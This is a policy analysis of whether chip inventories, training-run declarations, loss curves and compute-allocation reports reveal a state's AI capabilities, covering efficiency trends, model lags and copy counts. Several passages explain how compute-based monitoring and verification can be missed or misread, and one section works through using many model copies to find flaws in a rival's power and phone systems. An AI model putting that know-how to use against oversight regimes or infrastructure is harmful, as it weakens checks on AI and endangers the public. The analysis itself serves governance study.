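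### From a chip count to a training run

If the chips again reach 40% of their top speed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. A million H100s would finish it in just under three days.

Huawei's campus at Horinger could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks if its chips averaged 40% of their top speed. Its estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips would take 34 days if each has a top speed of 0.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. That speed is slightly above Huawei's published figure, and Hart (2026), in *Huawei Ascend 910C Closes Gap With Nvidia H100*, gives a range of 60 to 80% of an H100's speed. At the bottom of that range, the 910Cs would take 46 days. The run would take 36 days using Cottier and Bye's total of 81,000 H100-equivalents, which includes the site's older chips. The uncertainty in that total matters more, because their 90% range gives run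 times from three weeks to more than eleven. Huawei's chips may also average less than 40% of their top speed. That share depends partly on software, and Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, list better software among the improvements Huawei is still planning.

The table extends the calculation to larger stocks. The last row assumes, unrealistically, that every chip available to China works on one run.

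| Chips | H100-equivalents | Time for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Largest run in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | 81,000 | 36 days | 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Colossus 2 | about 1.1 million | 2.6 days | 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| China, all sources | 2.8 million | 25 hours | 9.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

A stock of chips sets a rate of computation, so a state could get a bigger run out of the same chips by letting it go on for longer. Improving methods limit how much this helps. Suppose a developer fixes its methods on the day the run starts, and better methods make each FLOP six times as productive every year. A run of *L* years that ends on a given date then uses methods that are worse, by a factor of 6^L, than those available on that date. Its value is proportional to L × 6^(−L), which is greatest when L = 1/ln 6, or about 200 days. If methods improve only threefold a year, the best length is about 330 days.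 The last column of the table could therefore be two or three times too low, but hardly ten times.

Even so, the ceiling is far above a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The 29,000 chips that could complete such a run in 100 days are about 1% of ChinaTalk's central estimate for China, and less than 2% of the bottom of its range. Washington therefore does not need an inventory to know that China has enough chips for the run. A 1% error in an inventory of 2.8 million H100-equivalents would also be 28,000 H100-equivalents, about enough to train the model.

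### What training compute buys

How much the ceiling matters depends on what a run of a given size produces. In 2024, there was a strong case that more training compute produced more capable models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) relied on scaling laws, which describe how a model gets better at predicting text as its developer uses more compute for pretraining. Models that predict text better tend to be better at other things too. Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators count only pretraining compute, because later adjustments usually took about 1% as much compute, and never more than 14% in the large models they knew of. But they acknowledged that work after pretraining could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

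That exception has since grown. Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which probably started from the same pretrained model and then went through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. This extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used for pretraining. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before it answered. The analysis judged that using the same compute for more pretraining would have changed the scores very little.

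A developer can also gain capability from compute that isn't counted in its own training run. In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger one, called the teacher, so part of the compute was used by whoever trained the teacher. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Developers also use existing models to write training text. For Microsoft's phi-4, this took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. After training, a model with access to a programming environment or a search engine can do things it can't do alone.

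Heim and Koessler defended compute as an initial filter, an inexpensive way to decide which models a regulator should examine more closely. Epoch AI still saw some value in that use, since the strongest models will probably keep coming from the developers that spend the most. A filter can work even if it misses the occasional strong model, but a compute total puts a ceiling on a state's AI only if no strong model could be built with less compute than expected. Scaling laws don't establish that, because they describe how one method improves with more compute, not what a better method could do with less.

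### Anthropic's disclosure

In early December 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave the clearest evidence yet of how much a modest training run can produce. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's pretraining loss curve in reply to a similar release by OpenAI. Pretraining loss measures how badly a newly trained model predicts text. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and his co-founder Sam McCandlish also said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, in many cases much less. Outsiders had usually overestimated the compute used.

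McCandlish clarified on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The figure covers only "most" released models, so the largest may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from outside the companies, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. The disclosure also covers only single runs, not the experiments that preceded them. Nesov suspects that Anthropic may have made one of the cheaper models, Opus 4.8, partly by distilling a larger one, in which case training the larger model was part of what it took to make Opus 4.8.

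Nesov, a careful outsider, had guessed that the first Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but he now thinks they took about half the chip time he had assumed. Part of the confusion arises because a FLOP count doesn't specify the number format. Most chips perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones, and Nvidia's newer Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many. Two runs of 10²⁶ FLOP can therefore take quite different lengths of time on the same chips, so a rival that converts a stock of chips into a ceiling on training compute also has to guess the number format.

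Anthropic had a policy reason for the disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models are subject to their safety requirements, and since June Anthropic has wanted the threshold for large developers lowered to 10²⁵. The disclosure supports that proposal by showing how much the present threshold misses. But IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. He also accepted that publishing the figure would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage. The company is therefore unlikely to have understated its compute to escape regulation.

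Kaplan goes further, and 机器之心 reports that he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in the future without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. If he is right, 29,000 H100s could be enough to train a frontier model, and a rival could not use a national total in the millions to set a useful upper limit on the best model a state could train.

However, Kaplan also thinks that compute remains perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need large amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two and a half days, leaving the rest of the year for other uses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of a developer's compute,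 with 64% going to research on capabilities, 19% to serving customers and 7% idle. On any similar split, a final run may need little compute only because a great deal of research came before it. A state with 29,000 chips might be able to repeat such a run if it had the recipe, but it is much less clear that it could have found the recipe itself.

The post by backslashN called the disclosure very bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such agreement, Plan A, would have developers publish their advances in training methods, on the reasoning that monitors would be watching every cluster big enough to use them. If a frontier model needs less compute than the planners assumed, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He supposed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods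 found since then cut the compute needed to a third. Matching Fable 5 would then still take 10²⁶ FLOP, and matching its successors would take more. Both may be right over different periods, since the required cluster shrinks every year and nobody outside the companies knows how small it already is.

### How fast efficiency changes

A rival that wants to turn a stock into a ceiling must know the state's algorithmic efficiency at the time, and the published estimates of how fast it improves disagree. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began by building a common scale of capability. Most tests of AI are useful only for a short time, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones get nearly all of them right. To connect the tests, they assumed that a model *m* taking a benchmark *b* scores

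score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* is how sharply scores on it rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They fitted this to 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and found that the best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

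The scale does not factor in compute, so it can be used to compare how much compute developers needed to reach a given level in different years. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improved about sixfold a year. An earlier estimate, which some of the same researchers helped produce, was threefold. Such estimates are sensitive to the starting model. If a developer reached some level by using a lot of compute with a mediocre method, everyone who reaches it later will look very efficient by comparison.

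Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes with public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. They found that better text had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two effects multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year.

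The runs in that experiment were no larger than 10¹⁹ FLOP, ten million times smaller than the ones regulators worry about, which may explain much of the difference. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little or even harm in small runs and help more as runs grow. In an example with made-up numbers, one design saves 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A rival therefore can't apply the same efficiency multiplier to every stock of compute, because a state with more compute may get more from the same idea.

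Even a perfect count of China's chips would leave a rival with a larger uncertainty about China's methods. ChinaTalk's high estimate for China is 2.7 times its low one. If methods improve sixfold a year, that gap equals less than seven months of progress, and if they improve threefold, about eleven months. A rival whose knowledge of Chinese methods was a year out of date would therefore make a larger error than one who mistook one end of the range for the other.

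A rival probably can't infer from a small stock of compute that a state's methods are poor, because researchers have discovered many useful methods with little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and estimated how much compute the experiments in the original papers took. The original experiments on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in little more than a day. About half of the innovations would have been possible even if researchers had been limited to eight H100s, or to the total compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. Nine of the 36 required almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though testing them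 could take a lot of hardware for a short time.

Barnett notes that these numbers leave out failed experiments, which may have used far more compute than the successful ones the papers describe. Other researchers often confirmed an idea at large scale only later. The study also excludes whatever closed developers have kept secret and everything that happens after pretraining. The experiments' total FLOP is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s by 2028.

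A thousand H100s is still a tiny part of China's or the United States' stock. Both countries plainly have enough compute to invent the typical published improvement, so a total doesn't help a rival judge whether a developer in either country could do it. A total might be more informative about improvements that show up only in very large runs. But developers are least likely to publish those improvements, so there is little evidence about the cases in which the size of the stock would matter most.

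### Whose chips, and where

A country's total compute is currently a poor guide to what its largest developer can do, because the chips belong to many owners and neither government has publicly pooled its country's chips for a single run. Epoch AI expects the leading developers' share of the world's compute to grow, perhaps considerably within a few years, which would make national totals a better guide.

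The chips' location matters most for pretraining, which needs fast links between them. Smuggled chips scattered in small lots add to China's total but do little to increase the size of the largest training run it can do. Huawei's documents indicate that Horinger has "hypernode" servers, in which many chips work as one system, so it is a more serious training site than its share of the total suggests. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, since separate copies of a model can attempt problems without exchanging much data. Researchers are also developing ways to pretrain across distant sites, which Barnett thinks could become a significant problem for rules that limit large runs.

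None of this makes much difference for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, because Horinger alone is sufficient, but it would matter for the next generation. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big pretraining run will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Horinger would need almost 18 months for that, which is too long to be sensible, but five sites of its size could do it in 107 days if they could work together. Whether China could match such a run from its own territory would depend on the size of its clusters and the links between them, which a rival could judge better with an inventory of each site but not with a single national figure.

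The assumption that a state must rely on its own stock is weaker still. Chinese developers rent chips abroad, and through distillation they can benefit from compute that American companies paid for. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers that make it up. A state with no training clusters can have a model a few months behind the best, so its own stock does not firmly limit the models it can obtain.

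### A large compute gap and a small model lag

If chips fixed a country's ceiling, China's models should trail America's by roughly as much as its chips would predict. One can estimate how much that is. Suppose that both countries use equally good methods, that methods improve sixfold a year, and that training runs grow fourfold a year, the long-run rate in Heim and Koessler. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 24-fold a year. A country whose runs are *R* times smaller will reach the leader's present level after

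lag = ln R / ln 24

years. A fivefold gap gives about 6 months, a tenfold gap nearly 9 and a sixteenfold gap 10 or 11. If runs have stopped growing, as Anthropic's disclosure might suggest, only methods improve, and the sixteenfold gap gives 19 months.

The measured lags are mostly shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each major open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4. By the formula above, a 93-day lag corresponds to a gap of only about 2.2-fold in effective compute. The published estimates of the gap in chips run from fivefold to sixteenfold, and Somala and Bye expect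 Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open-weight model at hacking and related skills, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched closed models from six or seven months earlier. Seven months would correspond to a gap of about sixfold, within the range of the chip estimates. The discrepancy is therefore large on general tests but may disappear on cyber skills, which are closer to what a defense ministry cares about.

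All these lags may be too short. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An unreleased model that Anthropic had in November scores almost 7 points above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, on its internal capability index. That gap is larger than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, but they publish less about them.

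Even a lag of a year would not show that a shortage of chips had caused it. On Raschka's index, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro, though Amazon is not short of chips. A follower can also do well with less compute, partly because it knows that a result is possible, can read some of how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's outputs. A compute total may therefore be a better guide to which country can stay in front than to how far behind the other must be.

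### How many copies a state can run

A stock has a much firmer connection to the amount of AI a state can use at once. Running a language model takes about two FLOP per active parameter for each token it produces. Parameters are the numbers that make up the model, active ones are those it uses for a given token, and a token is a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. The number of copies that can run at the same time is therefore about

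copies = N × 10¹⁵ × v / (2 × P × r)

where *P* is the number of active parameters, *r* is the number of tokens each copy produces per second and *v* is the fraction of the chips' top speed that they reach while doing it. This fraction is usually lower than in training, because the chips spend more time fetching data from memory.

Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters. If *v* is 10% and each copy writes 50 tokens a second, which is faster than anyone reads, one H100-equivalent can support about two copies of a model this size. China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents could support about 6 million copies if they did nothing else. Across the 90% range for the stock, the total is about 4 to 11 million copies.

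The number of copies depends on the model. Raschka lists Amazon's Ergo with 55 billion active parameters, which would allow about eight times as many copies. But if the model is open-weight, the rival can count its parameters and run it on its own chips to measure how much compute each copy needs. The main thing the rival doesn't know is then how much compute the other state has, and a verified total would supply that figure.

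Several weaknesses in the training argument don't apply to running AI. Copies that work on separate tasks can run in different cities, so scattered chips count almost as much as concentrated ones. A state that downloads or steals a model doesn't have to train it but still needs chips to run it. A state with a small stock of chips also can't compensate by taking longer, because a model needed today can't run on next month's compute. Doubling the stock doubles the number of copies a state can run, whereas doubling its largest training run is worth less than five months of progress in methods at the sixfold rate. Rented capacity remains a weakness in the argument, although a foreign provider can cut it off in a crisis.

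A total in H100-equivalents may understate how much AI a state can run, since it leaves out memory. Huawei's 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, which Hart considers an advantage for running large models. Tencent reportedly said in November that Chinese chips can handle the AI services in its cloud. Chips that are disappointing for training may therefore still be good enough to run models developed by others.

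More compute can also make each copy better. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman 2026) distinguishes models that improve with extra compute per task only up to the amount they used in training from models that keep improving beyond it. Tillman thinks the second kind is fairly recent and that developers are still learning to exploit it, partly by having many copies work on one problem. If two states run the same model of this kind, the one that can use a hundred times as much compute on a hard task may get an answer that the other can't. A state's compute stock can therefore affect its peak capability by determining how much compute it can use to run the model.

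### Cyber operations and automated research

The work of finding flaws in software can be divided among many copies of a model, so if two states have models of similar quality, the one running more copies will finish first. One copy can examine a power company's control system while another examines a phone network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thorough search of one program takes a copy 100 hours. A state that sets aside 28,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run about 56,000 copies, can search 56,000 programs in just over four days. A state with a tenth as many copies needs about six weeks to search the same programs. Before it finishes, the first state can repair the flaws it found in its own systems or exploit those it found in the other's.

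The number of copies a state can run probably matters most when the two sides' models are close in ability. They are roughly close now on general tests, but less clearly so in cyber. The number matters less when one side's model is weaker, because some software flaws are beyond a weaker model however many times it tries. A lag of six or seven months in cyber skills might be enough to put the important flaws out of reach.

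A state that automates AI research needs chips both to run the AI researchers and to run their experiments. If it used all its chips for the researchers, it would have none left for experiments. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering at the leading laboratories about 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labor, and developing better methods also takes compute for experiments. The same source guesses that better methods account for 60 to 80% of AI progress. If so, the chips a state has for research today affect how efficiently it can train models next year, and the number of AI copies it can run helps determine how good its best future model will be.

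Some proposals for slowing AI would limit the compute used for research. Larsen and Dean would have auditors verify how developers divide their compute, and would then cap the share that goes to capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by about a year. Their scheme does not depend on the size of the largest run. A rival trying to judge how fast a state's AI research could move would likewise want to know the share of compute devoted to research as well as the total stock, but an inventory contains only the total.

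## What training-run declarations say about timelines and priorities

A chip inventory shows what a state could do, and a training-run declaration adds what one of its developers plans to do and when. In a hypothetical declaration under an agreement like Daley's, a commercial developer gives notice of a pretraining run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that will start on March 1, 2027 and last 90 days. The national inventory lists 200,000 H100-equivalents at the site, and the stated purpose is a general-purpose language model.

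### What each field reveals

The size of the run is limited evidence of how capable the finished model will be, because the rival may misjudge how efficient the developer's training methods are. If methods improve sixfold a year and the developer is six months behind where the rival places it, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP will produce only the capability the rival expects from 2 × 10²⁶. Size is better evidence of the project's priority. Reserving every chip at the site for 90 days takes 432 million chip-hours, or about $860 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Few developers could pay for many such runs a year, so this one will probably produce either a flagship model or a teacher model for training several smaller ones.

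A rival learns little from the duration alone, but dividing the run's size by it gives the average speed the run needs, which is 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or 32% of the site's top speed. The developer could reach that average by using about 160,000 of the chips at 40% of their top speed, or all of them at 32%. In the second case, the rival learns how well the developer's engineers keep a very large cluster busy, which companies seldom publish. This would be a collateral inference, meaning a conclusion about something other than compliance that a rival draws from compliance data.

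Of the six fields, the start date probably adds the most to what a rival already knows. Satellites can show that a building has power and cooling, but not what its owner will run there next spring. A developer that commits to a date also expects to have its chips installed, its training text ready and its small trial runs finished by then, so the date is a clue to how far along the project is now. (It might also help a rival that wanted to disrupt the run.)

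If a Chinese developer declared a run of this size at a site full of Huawei chips, US officials would learn that the developer trusts those chips with its most expensive project. Chinese laboratories have mostly not said in their model documentation whether they use Huawei chips for such runs. If the site were in Malaysia, US officials would learn that the developer still depends on rented foreign capacity.

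A well-known laboratory's name is useful mainly because it lets a rival interpret the other fields using what it already knows about that laboratory, such as how long its last model took to appear and how good it was. An unfamiliar name would be informative by itself. A small company with $860 million of computing time probably has a large backer, and a defense ministry that declared such a run would reveal a program that no public estimate includes.

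The stated purpose is the weakest field in a declaration, because a developer can easily misstate it and the other side can hardly check it. Even a truthful answer reveals little about how the model will be used, since a developer can adapt a general-purpose model to intelligence work after the run without having planned to when it filed the declaration.

### Forecasting when the model will be in use

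A rival would want to use the start date to estimate when the model would be ready for use. The declaration covers only pretraining, which is followed by reinforcement learning and other training, testing, and preparation for release. The table gives invented estimates that a rival might reasonably make for these later stages.

| Step | Best guess | 90% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to the start | 2 weeks | ± 2 weeks |
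| Declared length of the run | 13 weeks | none |
| Overrun | 3 weeks | ± 3 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning and other later training | 14 weeks | ± 8 weeks |
| Testing and preparation for release | 6 weeks | ± 4 weeks |
| Total | 38 weeks | ± 10 weeks |

If the errors are independent, the margins combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(2² + 3² + 8² + 4²) ≈ 10 weeks

Counting from March 1, the best guess for the release date is November 22, 2027, with a range from mid-September to late January 2028. The errors in the estimates for each step may not be independent, because a developer that struggles with pretraining could also struggle with the later steps. If all the errors were in the same direction, the margin would be 17 weeks on either side of the November date.

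Suppose that without the declaration the rival could estimate the start date only to within 20 weeks and the length of the run to within 6 weeks. The same calculation then gives a margin of 23 weeks, so the declaration cuts the margin by more than half, to 10 weeks. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the later training, which the declaration does not describe. If the rival knew exactly how long that training would take, the margin would fall to 5 weeks. Knowing the exact start date instead would leave the margin close to 10 weeks.

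The 20 weeks assumed here between pretraining and release may be too short. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023, which is at or just beyond the long end of the range used here. But competition has since given developers more reason to release models quickly.

A rival government may also care more about the model's first use inside the company or the state than about its release. In the example, the model could be working by about October 11, before final testing, and a developer in a hurry could use a rougher version even earlier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recently proposed that developers wait some days before using a newly trained model for AI capabilities research, as 机器之心 reports. Presumably developers normally start almost at once, since the proposal would otherwise make little sense.

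The forecast also depends on the run succeeding and the developer releasing the resulting model. Some runs fail, and some models are used only to train other models. A careful rival would therefore separately estimate the chance that a declared run leads to no release.

A partial disclosure, such as a delay announced without the original start date, can be much less useful than it looks. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and spend the time on alignment research and on protecting its models from theft. Nobody outside the company knows the original start date. If that date had not yet passed on November 30, the run won't start before about January 11, 2027, but an outsider can't tell how much later it will start.

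### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

Two companies have recently published measurements that included unreleased models. OpenAI was first, on November 22, 2026, with *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reported the perplexity of the company's base models, the raw products of pretraining. Perplexity is pretraining loss on a different scale. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted developers to agree on common limits based partly on this measure. He conceded that publishing the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

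Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the curve for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had tested 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of text from its codebase that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the results, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

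An outsider can use that trend to estimate how far OpenAI's private work is ahead of its public models. According to 机器之心, GPT-6.2 Astra, the best released model, has a loss of 0.761, and the unreleased model has a loss of 0.732. The gap of 0.029 equals about ten weeks of progress at the recent rate.

The curve reveals much less about when OpenAI trained its models. According to Raschka (2026) in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the chart places each model at its release or evaluation date. A base model might have been finished long before. The chart also omits each run's size, length and site. OpenAI thus disclosed how well its pretraining had turned out, but almost nothing that a declaration would contain. A rival with both the curve and a declaration could work out how efficiently the company trains.

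Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published on December 4, includes three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026, with losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225. Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, has a loss of 0.237. So by August, before it released Fable 5.2, Anthropic had a model with about the same loss, though not necessarily the same base model. The September model scored 181.8 on Anthropic's own capability index, above Fable 5.2's 179.4. Anyone who judged Anthropic in November by the models it was selling would therefore have underestimated what it had in September.

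The unreleased models also suggest that figures for released models alone would have understated Anthropic's recent progress. The loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and at a rate of about 0.043 a year between Mythos Preview in April 2026 and the November internal model. Released models account for only 0.013 of the 0.025 drop since April. The comparison is crude because it uses only end points.

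These results do not show which company is ahead. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's point that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Even the shape of OpenAI's curve is in doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend may be an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and it changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces for a model, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The figures may not correct for that change. Mowshowitz himself thinks the acceleration is probably real.

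### Whether a large run still marks a jump in capability

This information matters to a rival only if better pretraining leads to stronger AI. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that AI laws relied too heavily on that assumption. Pretraining seemed to be reaching its limits, and companies were turning to models that reason at length during use. Daley accepts that reasoning can add capabilities without a new training run, and treats a declared run as a warning sign rather than a measure of capability.

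OpenAI's models support Caputo's point about the period he was describing. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, yet they score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss than o3 but scores only 137, so a rival that ranked those two models by pretraining would have put them in the wrong order. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from June 2024 to February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

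Scores rose about 49 points from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 176.4. The first 22 of those points, up to o3, came with almost no change in loss. A monitor who watched only for big pretraining runs could have missed close to half of the improvement. The share may be higher, because the later models also went through reinforcement learning.

Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, and then a large gain by GPT-6.2. Large runs have therefore marked a jump in some years but not in others. Cotra and colleagues also found, according to 机器之心, that OpenAI's capability scores had not accelerated as much as the fall in its loss. A rival that saw the loss falling seven times as fast and expected capability to improve seven times as fast would have been badly wrong.

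A rival can infer more about coming advances from a declaration than from the absence of one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think existing base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher fairly efficiently. If they are right, a state could take the most important step in its AI program in a year when it declares no large pretraining run. An agreement could count reinforcement learning toward a run's size, but that training probably added less than a tenth to o1's total training compute. With the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would not have needed a declaration even if all training counted.

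### How compute allocation shows priorities

Compute allocation is the division of compute among training, research experiments, serving users and other uses. Suppose two states each hold 3 million H100-equivalents, but one uses 65% of them (1.95 million) for research to improve AI and the other uses 25% (750,000). Their inventories look identical, even though the second state serves far more users or leaves more of its chips idle. A rival that fears being overtaken would worry about the first state, whereas one that expects to compete for customers might worry about the second.

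In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026, Anthropic named allocation as one of three measures it wants frontier developers to track. Part of its argument, quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026), is that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic also reported that in the week of July 13–20, safety work took about 6% of its AI research compute and research led by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

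Both figures are shares of Anthropic's research compute, not its total compute. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. If research took two-thirds, safety work was about 4% of total compute. This estimate is rough because it combines spending with chip time, and six months of data with a single week. The original shares are also weak evidence because they cover only that week, and one large run starting or ending could shift them considerably.

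Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. OpenAI also quadrupled its computing power in 2025, so research must have had far more compute than before, and its smaller share doesn't show that OpenAI had come to care less about it. A company with few customers will also have a high research share whatever its priorities are. To infer a company's priorities from its research share, a rival also needs to know the company's total compute and roughly how much demand it faces.

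Larsen and Dean propose that AI companies publish such figures every two weeks and have an outside auditor verify each report. Each company would log every job on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the dates and the person or account responsible. It would convert the chip-hours to a common unit and use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. The report would give the shares that went to capabilities research, other research, serving customers, screening for misuse and idle time. It would also include an error estimate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish the figures where misreporting has consequences, eventually in financial disclosures. Anthropic's filing already includes coarse figures of this kind.

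Larsen and Dean intend the reports to show whether a company that promises to slow down is doing so. In their example, a company that slows down cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to about 20% and raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%. A rival state would see such a change within weeks. It would learn much less about the company's schedule, because pretraining runs, experiments and most reinforcement learning all count as capabilities research. A company could finish one flagship model and begin the next without any obvious change in the published shares.

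A rival could also misread the main category, capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss useful capabilities work. That suits a limit on research, but the published share for that category will then tend to exaggerate how much a developer is doing to advance AI.

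A rival would learn little about military use from the reports, which have no category for it. A defense ministry's use of a commercial model would be counted under "serving customers," and the scheme would not cover a ministry's own cluster. An agreement between states could add a line for defense and intelligence. If a state with 3 million H100-equivalents reported 8% on that line, a rival would learn that about 240,000 were set aside for those uses, enough to run roughly half a million copies of a model the size Nesov guesses for Opus 4. No public source offers anything close to that. The line might also show that defense gets little, which could reassure a rival or embolden it.

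Small shares would be unreliable in either case. Larsen and Dean think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of a company's total compute, the error for a company with 1.2 million H100-equivalents would be 72,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as the whole Horinger campus.

### What developers already tell regulators in confidence

Some governments already collect the kind of information a declaration would contain, without publishing it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, so notice can come before the run is over. The Commission's AI Office can also ask for the compute used, the training time and the energy consumption. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.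 The law applies to any developer that offers its models in Europe, so American and Chinese companies may have to give a foreign authority some of the information that an agreement between their governments would require.

The United States came closer to requiring advance declarations, then dropped the plan. An executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report training that was under way or planned, and owners of large clusters to report their location and computing power. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, covering runs above 10²⁶ operations planned for the following six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final. California's SB 53 instead requires large developers to submit regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from the models they use internally. The state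 keeps these summaries out of its public records.

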